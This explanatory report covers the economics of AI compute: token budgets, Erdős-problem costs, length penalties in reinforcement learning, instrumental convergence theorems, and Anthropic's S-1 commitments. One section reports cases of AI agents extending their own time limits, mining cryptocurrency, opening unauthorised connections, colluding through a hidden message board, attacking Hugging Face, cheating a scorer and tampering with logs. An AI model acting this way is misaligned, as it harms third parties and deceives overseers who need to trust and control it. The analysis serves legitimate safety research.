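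Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI fitted a power law to the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. By that estimate, a task that takes a person ten times longer needs five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. On cyber tasks, the best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours at an 80% success rate with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. The limit also affected the apparent rate of progress, since the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

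A score reported without its budget can therefore mislead. A small budget can hide what a model is able to do, and a huge one can make an impractically expensive method look like a breakthrough. For example, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in 2024 to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

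METR suggests a single score is good enough when extra spending hardly changes it. Otherwise, testers need a measure that takes spending into account. One option is the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a human given the same money. Agents usually outperform humans on small budgets but fall behind on large ones, so hiring a person becomes the better choice beyond the horizon.

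### Five Erdős problems for $220,000

Under the official limit of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems, and the other four models solved none. Including Epoch AI's unofficial attempts, Astra had solved five by the time the results came out in September 2026.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
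| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

During the official run, Astra disproved Problem 1, which dates from 1931, but the solution cost $405, which was over the limit. Astra could spend that much only because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, and Epoch AI had metered it at the lower prices of an older model. Epoch AI excluded the solution after recalculating the costs, so the official score was two out of 68. It would have been three if the limit had been $405.

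The extra attempts found more solutions, but at a much higher cost per solution. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much for two and a half times as many solutions. Most of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at 56 other conjectures. These failures don't prove that the system can't solve those problems, since even with a 20% chance of success per attempt, three attempts would all fail about half the time.

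The cheapest successful attempts at the five problems cost less than $1,600 in total, a figure that would sound astonishing if Epoch AI had published only those attempts. The blogger Zvi raised the same issue about OpenAI's own results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, calling them fantastic for $2,000 but pointing out that the price left out any failed attempts and the cost of developing Astra.

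By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI. Many of the solutions came in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. AI companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much compute they used, so outsiders can't tell how much of such a jump comes from a better model and how much from more compute.

### Paying during training or during use

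Developers can sometimes choose between spending more on training a model and spending more on running it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra $100 million of training would cut the cost of a task from $10 to $1. The training would pay for itself after about 11 million tasks. If the task is rarer than that, it is cheaper to let the existing model work longer.

Toby Ord, whose doubts about reinforcement learning were covered in the previous section, also thinks that scaling it up improves performance less than scaling up inference compute by the same factor. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, he based this view on two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model, both showing scores on a maths competition. About 100 times more inference compute raised the score from around 20% to 80%, while about 100 times more reinforcement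 learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. The odds of a correct answer therefore rose roughly sixteenfold with inference compute and fourfold with reinforcement learning. Matching the sixteenfold gain through reinforcement learning would take two successive 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times the compute.

Epoch AI agrees that letting a model work longer is often the cheaper option for tasks it can already solve, but doubts the 10,000 figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, which contained only a few points. In a separate study at much smaller scale, one training method improved more than twice as steeply as another. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a small part of training costs.

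Reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do tasks that the old model could not have done with any amount of extra work. But it does this largely by teaching the model to make good use of longer reasoning and more tool calls, so users pay for the longer work each time they use the model, in addition to what the developer pays for training.

### Does the cost stay high?

Ord concludes that inference costs will increasingly hold back AI progress. If each advance depends on models working longer, the best models become much more expensive to use. Having more customers reduces each customer's share of the training cost, but not the cost of running the model for each of them.

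Epoch AI expects the price of a new capability to fall quickly, even if it starts high, because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and chips get cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens of output to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 could reach the same score with about 5 million tokens, at around a third of the cost. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the top of that range, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

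Ord and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to, because Ord is mostly describing the price of the best available result and Epoch AI the price of a result that somebody has already achieved. Gundlach and colleagues measured both, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. For models that offered the best value at the time, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year (uncertainty range 2 to 12) on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and about 12 a year (5 to 26) on a maths test. But the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

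Inference can get cheaper while setting a new record gets more expensive. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came from spending more. Scores for the best-value models on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast with cost held constant, which supports Ord. The effect was much smaller on the maths test and software engineering, where they suspect reinforcement learning improved models without directly making them more expensive to run.

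Spending on inference can also rise because systems attempt longer tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates this kind of growth from growth in cost relative to a human doing the same task. An agent that spends $100 on a week's work may be cheaper relative to a human than one that spends $5 on an hour's work. In another analysis, Redwood capped spending at between a quarter and a thirty-second of the human cost, and time horizons grew just as fast. The author acknowledges that models may succeed mainly on long tasks that happen to be cheap. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that recent progress depended on unaffordable amounts of inference.

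The newest price data cast some doubt on Epoch AI's position. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) matched 21,024 advertised prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a range of 10% to 59%, compared with the 80% that a fivefold fall would represent. Almost all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, rather than from price cuts on existing models, and none of it came after December 2025.

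The gap arises partly because Gundlach and colleagues followed the best-value models, while Zhu averaged over the whole market, including models that a careful buyer would avoid. But in Zhu's data, even the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. Prices per token also leave out any saving from models that need fewer tokens to finish a job.

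Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish any decline. That test was weak because it applied token counts from the summer of 2026 to every earlier month. It also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind a newer Epoch AI estimate, so it can't refute that estimate, which puts the fall at about thirteenfold a year. Epoch AI published the figure in September 2026 and claimed in the headline that AI's price was falling faster than that of any other transformative technology.

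Zhu also warns that newer models may have seen benchmark questions in training, a problem that applies to all the estimates based on benchmarks. Six of the ten tests that anchored the capability scale showed signs of this. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of models, but under one statistical method it cut the estimated yearly price fall from 53% to 30%. If a cheap new model matches an old one on familiar questions but does worse on real work, its buyers aren't getting the same capability for less money. Epoch AI has a similar worry about small models trained to imitate larger ones, which seem more brittle than their scores suggest.

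The evidence therefore supports Epoch AI's claim that the price of a given capability is falling, but the yearly factor of 5 to 10 looks optimistic for what ordinary buyers pay. Ord's argument holds up better for people who need the best result available now, since they can't wait for the price to fall. A chip shortage would widen the difference between these groups. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would raise the price of the most capable systems and push everyday users towards smaller models, though it also predicts that those models would quickly catch up with today's best.

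## Whether AI systems themselves are driven to seek more resources

The claim that AI systems seek more computing power can mean two things. One is that training rewards a model for using more of the compute it already has, for example by reasoning at greater length. The other, known as instrumental convergence, is that a capable agent would try to get resources nobody had given it, because they would help with almost any goal. Experiments with existing models provide direct evidence about what training rewards, while people still argue over instrumental convergence mostly with thought experiments and theorems.

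### Rewards with and without a charge for compute

Suppose that in reinforcement learning a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A model's average reward on a question is then its chance of answering correctly, which depends on how many tokens of reasoning it writes. Call that chance $P(n)$ for $n$ tokens. If the developer subtracts a charge $c$ for each token, the average reward becomes

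$$P(n) - cn$$

The table uses invented numbers for a single question, with a charge of 0.01 per thousand tokens.

| Tokens of reasoning | Average reward, no charge | Average reward with charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 4,000 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 8,000 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 16,000 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 32,000 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Without a charge, 32,000 tokens is the best length in the table, even though the last 16,000 tokens add only one percentage point to the chance of success. Training favours longer reasoning until the extra length stops helping or the model reaches a length limit. With the charge, the best length is 8,000 tokens, because going from 8,000 to 16,000 would add 0.03 to the chance of success but raise the charge by 0.08. In general, the model does best if it stops when the next token would add less than $c$ to its chance of being right.

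A reward given only for correct answers doesn't directly reward length. If extra reasoning made no difference, long and short answers would earn the same reward, and if it introduced mistakes, training would favour shorter answers.

A sensible charge also depends on the answer's value. The charge in the table suits a correct answer worth $1 and tokens that cost $10 per million. If the answer were worth $100, the charge would fall to 0.0001 per thousand tokens, and 32,000 tokens would again be the best length. So even a model trained with an accurate charge for compute would use a lot of it on valuable questions.

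### How reasoning grew longer in DeepSeek's training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training run close to the case where a model isn't penalised for using more computation. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model without first showing it human examples of reasoning. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The reward didn't depend on length. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training favoured those that scored above their average.

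The model's average answer grew steadily longer during training. It increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, and its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek's engineers raised the limit on output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps. Both accuracy and average length jumped at that point, which suggests the old limit had been holding the model back. The model used the extra tokens, but it was the engineers who decided to allow them.

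Reasoning doesn't always get longer when models are rewarded for correct answers. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes attempts to get similar results from models that had already been trained to follow instructions. Their answers became much shorter early in training and stayed short. When the researchers rewarded length directly, the answers grew but accuracy stayed about the same. Longer reasoning therefore seems to emerge from a correctness reward when the model can use extra tokens to reach correct answers, which these models mostly couldn't do.

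### What length penalties achieved

Developers can build a penalty for long answers into the reward. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), the researchers subtracted up to 0.5, in proportion to how much of the maximum length an answer used, and gave no reward to answers that ran over the limit. If a correct answer earns 1, a correct answer that uses half the maximum length would receive 0.75. This worked surprisingly well on a yes-or-no task about flaws in stories, though the researchers suspected that the right balance would be harder to find for long pieces of writing.

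A cruder method gives zero reward to any answer over a fixed length and otherwise ignores length. *DLER* (2025) reports that this shortened the average answer of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 by over 70%, with no lasting loss of accuracy. Earlier attempts had lost accuracy, which *DLER* attributes to poor optimisation methods rather than the penalty.

Penalizing long reasoning is more of a problem on hard questions. Suppose a question takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and the model succeeds only 5% of the time. With the penalty from the table, a serious attempt earns an average reward of 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, while a wild guess incurs almost no penalty. Training would teach the model to give up on the questions where practice might have helped. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty for every reasoning step badly damaged results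 on AIME. Concentrating the penalty on the least important steps avoided this and cut the average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens at the same accuracy.

Other methods vary the length penalty with the difficulty of the question. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, describes one that has the model attempt each question several times and penalises length more if most attempts succeed. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) compares each correct answer with the average length of the correct answers to the same question, and penalises the longer ones most heavily on easy questions. An answer that exceeds the length limit scores −1, lower than the 0 for a wrong answer. *APR* (2026) warns that penalties based on the length of a whole answer can still lead the model to drop steps it needs.

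These experiments covered a narrow range of tasks, mostly ones with answers that a computer can check. Within that range, much of the extra length is unnecessary, and developers can train a model to use less compute. Models do tend to use more, but this tendency depends on a reward that people choose.

### From using resources to acquiring them

Instrumental convergence concerns what an agent might do to get more computing power, unlike a length penalty, which affects how a model uses what it is given. Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself, preserve its goals, improve itself and acquire resources.

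Bostrom gave the thesis its most quoted form in 2012. He wrote that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He also holds that intelligence is compatible with practically any final goal. His paperclip example rests on these two claims. He later concluded that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe.

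Bostrom infers from the usefulness of resources that agents are likely to pursue them. Most of the later argument is about whether that inference holds.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of the question mathematically. Their agent moves through a finite set of states by taking an action at each step, and it collects a reward that depends on its current state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if it collects as much discounted reward as possible.

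They defined the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, and $V^*_R$ is the most reward an agent could collect under $R$. $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

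Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine such states, its power would be 9/10.

Turner and colleagues connected having power to seeking it by counting reward functions. In a simple example, an agent must choose between being shut down and entering a room with two states, and it cares only about its average reward over the very long run. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2 and 3 among the shutdown state and the two states in the room. Shutdown is best in two of them, and entering the room in the other four. If the room had 99 states and all the rewards were different, shutdown would be best in only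 1% of arrangements.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If shutdown is best under some arrangement of rewards, swapping its reward with that of a state in the room makes entering the room best. Arrangements in which shutdown is best therefore can't outnumber those in which entering the room is best, whatever set of rewards one starts with. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. Avoiding the ghosts is best under most ways of assigning rewards, because death leads to a single final state, while survival leaves thousands within reach.

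The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally in a finite world whose structure contains the right symmetries. The theorem also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks usually hide part of the world from the agent and that trained systems are rarely optimal, but they still expect their main conclusions to apply in such cases.

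Turner and his coauthors conjectured, but didn't prove, that agents accumulate resources if they care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. They also described an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner softened an earlier, broader claim that agents tend to seek states that give them more control over the future. He still thought there was a good chance that someone could prove a general version.

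### A model that includes resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose paper supplied the Riemann hypothesis example earlier, did study resources directly. In their model, as Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an agent divides its resources among regions of a universe and tries to maximise the regions' total value. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will strip that region of resources whenever it can use them to gain more value elsewhere. If it does care about the region but could lose at most $c$ of value there, it will still strip the region when the gain elsewhere exceeds $c$.

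Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that anyone who expects an indifferent superintelligence to leave people alone must show that taking people's resources wouldn't be worthwhile for it. Thorstad agrees that indifferent agents would treat people badly, but finds this unsurprising. He gives the example of coffee beans, which he is indifferent to and grinds every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model doesn't determine how much weight the agent gives each region, so designers could give a high weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then have a reason to move resources into it.

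This seems the right reading of the model. It shows why indifferent agents would take resources when doing so is easy, but it provides no evidence about how often real agents will be indifferent.

### Useful to have or worth pursuing

Gallow argues against Bostrom's inference in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take time he values more and would probably fail. Whether an agent should pursue something depends on what the agent must give up, the risks and the alternatives, as well as how useful the thing would be. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to gather resources.

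Gallow argues that anyone who replies that such costs would be small for a superintelligence is assuming something about its desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want. The argument was supposed to work without such assumptions.

He then tested the thesis by supposing that an agent's desires are random and asking which choices those desires would tend to favour. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's current desires or give it more choices later, but no bias towards acquiring resources. Having more choices later can involve having more resources, as when money opens up new possibilities, but it doesn't have to.

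The result about future choices resembles Turner and colleagues' theorem, so the bias towards keeping options open has fairly solid support in these idealised models. The further claim that agents would hoard chips or money lacks such support. Gallow also notes that some of his results depend on the decision the agent faces. Extra computers would help far more in a long, open-ended task, such as proving as many theorems as possible in a year, than in fetching milk. Developers increasingly train agents for long tasks, so Gallow's milk example is less reassuring than it first appears.

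### How much power, and whose goals?

Thorstad's main objection is that an argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue power to the extreme of seeking permanent control of humanity. It isn't enough to show that power is useful and that agents would seek some of it. Most people, for example, pursue money to some extent, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks to control humanity permanently.

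Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers could solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same. In the second case, counting them is little help in predicting what the agent would do.

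This is a serious problem for using the theorem to make forecasts. The proportion of reward functions that favour shutdown depends on how finely the modeller divides up the alternatives, and the mathematics does not determine the right division. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its actual rewards, and that the behaviour of agents with rearranged rewards matters only if training could easily have produced such agents.

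In an online discussion, Jannes Elstner agrees that Turner's theorems concern a whole collection of possible agents, but points to later work by Victoria Krakovna that applies more directly to particular trained agents. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warned that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

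There is some evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. The keys were a useful resource during training, and the agent came to value them for themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

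That exchange is weak evidence about behaviour, because a model can describe the right action in a conversation and do something else during a long task with tools. Thorstad's standard of proof is meant for claims about human extinction or permanent loss of control, but an agent could take computing power without permission and cause real harm far short of that. Cases of actual misbehaviour are therefore more informative, although companies report them selectively and nobody knows how many uneventful runs they should be compared with.

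### Cases of systems exceeding their limits

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI described its AI Scientist, a system that wrote and ran machine-learning experiments, then wrote papers about them. When some experiments hit their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. This fits a very modest form of instrumental reasoning, since the system could edit the limit and doing so was the easiest way to finish the task. It doesn't suggest that the system valued computing time for its own sake.

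*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of an agent called ROME on Alibaba's cloud computers. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. They then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic occurred while the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions responsible. It had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

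According to the team, the tasks neither asked for mining nor required it. Mining diverted chips from training and raised costs. The team calls these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but doesn't explain what goal, if any, the mining served. This would be a clear case of instrumental convergence only if the money or extra capacity helped the agent achieve some other goal. The mining may instead have been an aim in itself or a pattern copied from training text. Of these cases, this one is the closest to an AI system acquiring resources, and also the hardest to interpret.

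The best-investigated case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

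Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the findings that the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked another company's systems mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They wanted that information to get a passing score, so computing power doesn't appear to have been their aim.

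This fits Bostrom's inference better than the mining does, because the agents pursued something useful to them despite considerable harm to others. But the test gave them their goal, and what they sought was specific to that test. The evidence about their motives is also limited. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that the investigators found spoofing in 7% of the transcripts they examined. A LessWrong discussion of the report also quotes one agent that decided not to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

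The attack may also connect the two claims about resources. If training rewards a high score and doesn't penalize effort or harm to third parties, then spending several days deceiving a scorer looks worthwhile even for a small improvement. Outsiders don't know whether these agents were trained that way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to check whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and expects this could take weeks or months.

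## Why companies keep buying more computing power, and how they pay for it

People decide how many chips a company buys or rents, and they have to weigh the price of extra compute against what it would earn. A simple model of this choice shows why a small change in prices or expectations can enormously change the amount worth buying.

### How much compute is worth buying

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, capability rises by roughly the same number of points each time training compute grows tenfold. Suppose each extra point also makes a system more valuable to its owner by a fixed percentage. Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the value by a fixed factor, so that

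$$V = vC^{k}$$

Here $V$ is value, and $C$ now stands for the amount of compute rather than capability. The constant $v$ covers everything else that affects earnings, such as the number of customers. The exponent $k$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which value rises when compute rises by 1%. For example, $k$ is 1 if ten times the compute makes a system ten times as valuable, and 0.8 if it makes the system 6.3 times as valuable.

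When a unit of compute costs $p$, the profit is $vC^k - pC$. For $k$ below 1, each extra unit adds less value than the one before, and the company should stop when the next unit would add only $p$. This happens at

$$C^{*} = \left(\frac{kv}{p}\right)^{1/(1-k)}$$

With $k = 0.8$, the exponent $1/(1-k)$ is 5. If new chips do 30% more work per dollar, the best purchase grows by a factor of $1.3^5$, or about 3.7. Each unit costs less, but the company buys so many more that its total spending still grows by a factor of $1.3^4$, or about 2.9.

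| $k$ | Growth in the best purchase | Growth in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| 0.6 | 1.9× | 1.5× |
| 0.8 | 3.7× | 2.9× |
| 0.9 | 13.8× | 10.6× |

Better algorithms or more customers would raise $v$, which has the same effect as a fall in the price of compute. Greater efficiency therefore doesn't necessarily lead developers to buy fewer chips.

If $k$ is exactly 1, the profit is $(v-p)C$. When $v$ is greater than $p$, every unit of compute pays for itself and the company should buy all it can. When $v$ is less than $p$, no unit does. If $k$ is above 1, doubling the compute more than doubles the value, so a large enough purchase is always profitable. Only financing and chip supply then limit how much the company buys, at least until its sales become large compared with the whole economy.

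Nobody knows the real value of $k$, but the comparison by Ho and colleagues between capability scores and time horizons allows a rough guess. It implied that ten times the training compute lets a model do jobs about four times as long. If customers paid in proportion to a job's length, $k$ would be about 0.6. It would be higher if longer jobs included new kinds of work that nobody would have given to a machine before, and lower if competition pushed prices down as models improved.

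A $k$ close to 1 can justify very large purchases of compute, but it also makes overbuilding easy and expensive. If $k$ is 0.8 and managers overestimate $v$ by 25%, they buy about three times as much compute as they should and make no profit. A larger overestimate produces a loss.

### Anthropic's accounts

Until October 2026, outsiders had to piece together the leading developers' finances mostly from press reports. On 26 October Anthropic published a prospectus (an S-1), which American companies must file before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq two days later.

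In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most $2.4 billion of this spending went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.9 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

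Serving customers is therefore very profitable on its own. After the cost of serving them, Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After marketing and partner fees as well, it kept 66 cents, up from 2 cents. These margins leave out the cost of developing models, which a company has to keep paying if it needs new models to hold on to its customers.

Anthropic's preferred measure is revenue per dollar of compute, which rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to a peak of $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It then fell to $1.72, according to 24-ore's *Anthropic shpenzoi 10 miliardë dollarë për fuqi llogaritëse në një tremujor*, an Albanian summary of reporting by TechCrunch. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports a compute bill of $9.9 billion, which gives almost the same ratio. The first row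 of this table comes from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

These accounts don't give a reliable value for $k$. In the model, a company that buys the best amount of compute spends the fraction $k$ of the resulting value on it, so with $k = 0.8$ it would earn $1.25 for each dollar spent. By that standard, the 2026 peak implies a $k$ of about 0.5, and the ratio in early 2025 implies 2.5, at which no finite purchase would be best.

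Growth rates give equally inconsistent estimates of $k$. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, compute spending rose 3.8-fold and revenue 14-fold, which would make $k$ about 2. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, compute spending rose by 77% and revenue by 47%, which would make it about 0.7. Over these periods, Anthropic also released better models, its customers found more uses for them, and in the third quarter it paid more for each unit of compute. The accounts show that compute spending and revenue have risen together, but not whether $k$ is above or below 1.

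### Ordering capacity a year or more ahead

Much of the change in revenue per dollar of compute comes from timing. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A quarter's compute bill therefore depends mainly on what managers expected more than a year earlier, while revenue depends on current demand. Anthropic links the rise to $2.08 to this delay. Demand grew faster than the capacity it had ordered, so Anthropic earned more per chip, and some of the apparent gain in efficiency came from underestimating demand.

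The same error became expensive in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that half of the quarter's compute bill was for capacity bought at short notice, which cost "significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

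Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) suggests another cause, the end of SpaceX's temporary discounts on computing power. Either way, Anthropic expects to buy even more short-term capacity soon.

Ordering too much could do greater damage. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in a podcast that a company could go bankrupt if it bought enough compute for tenfold yearly growth but grew only fivefold, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). For example, a company with $10 billion of revenue might expect $100 billion the following year and order $60 billion of compute. If its revenue grew only fivefold, to $50 billion, it couldn't pay the bill.

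Research reduces this risk somewhat, because it gives the company another use for spare capacity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dollar of compute earns $2 if customers need it and nothing if they don't. Ordering another dollar's worth makes sense only if there is more than a 50% chance that customers will need it. If researchers could use any spare compute for work worth 60 cents on the dollar, a 29% chance would be enough. Anthropic runs all its compute as a single pool, so it can move chips from customers to research when demand is weak. But the company has to pay its landlord now, and research may take years to produce any revenue.

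### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's October prospectus described the largest contracts but left the total blank, so journalists added them up. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) focuses on commitments the company can't cancel. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) separates cloud contracts from chip leases. Reuters had already reported a figure in September from a confidential draft, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Anthropic published its own total in November, and *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (Mint, 2026) gives a slightly later version.

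| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | Tully | The 70% of seven contracts, worth $630 billion, that Anthropic can't cancel |
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts only; leases of chips bring it to as much as $750 billion |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, through IBTimes UK | A decade of spending, from the confidential draft |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Deals named in the October prospectus, including some without a fixed price |
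| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Anthropic's own total in early November |
| $900.9 billion | Mint | A later version of Anthropic's own total |

Most of the differences are easy to trace. The seven contracts with stated amounts add up to about $637 billion, close to Tully's figure. Tom's Hardware also counted $125–150 billion of Google-designed chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and at least $20 billion of chips from AMD, a rival of Nvidia. Anthropic leaves both out of its total because the agreements don't fix a dollar amount. Its total is still larger, presumably because it includes contracts that the prospectus doesn't describe individually.

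The contracts also differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. Its agreement with SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, could cost $120.5 billion by 2029, but Anthropic will be able to leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The full amount is therefore more than Anthropic has to pay, though it does reflect how much capacity the company hopes to use.

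About $70 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments falls due within twelve months and roughly $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, with the rest due by 2045. If Anthropic paid the amount due by 2030 in equal instalments, it would owe about $105 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Marketing and partner fees took about 20% of revenue in the first half, so at that rate Anthropic would need about $130 billion in annual revenue to cover those costs and the compute, before paying its staff.

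That would require revenue to almost double, which would take less than two quarters at the third quarter's growth rate of 47%, or almost two years at 10% a quarter. The commitments are very large compared with Anthropic's present sales, but much less so given its recent growth. A sharp slowdown in the next year would be far more dangerous for the company than one in 2030, provided it stopped signing new contracts in the meantime.

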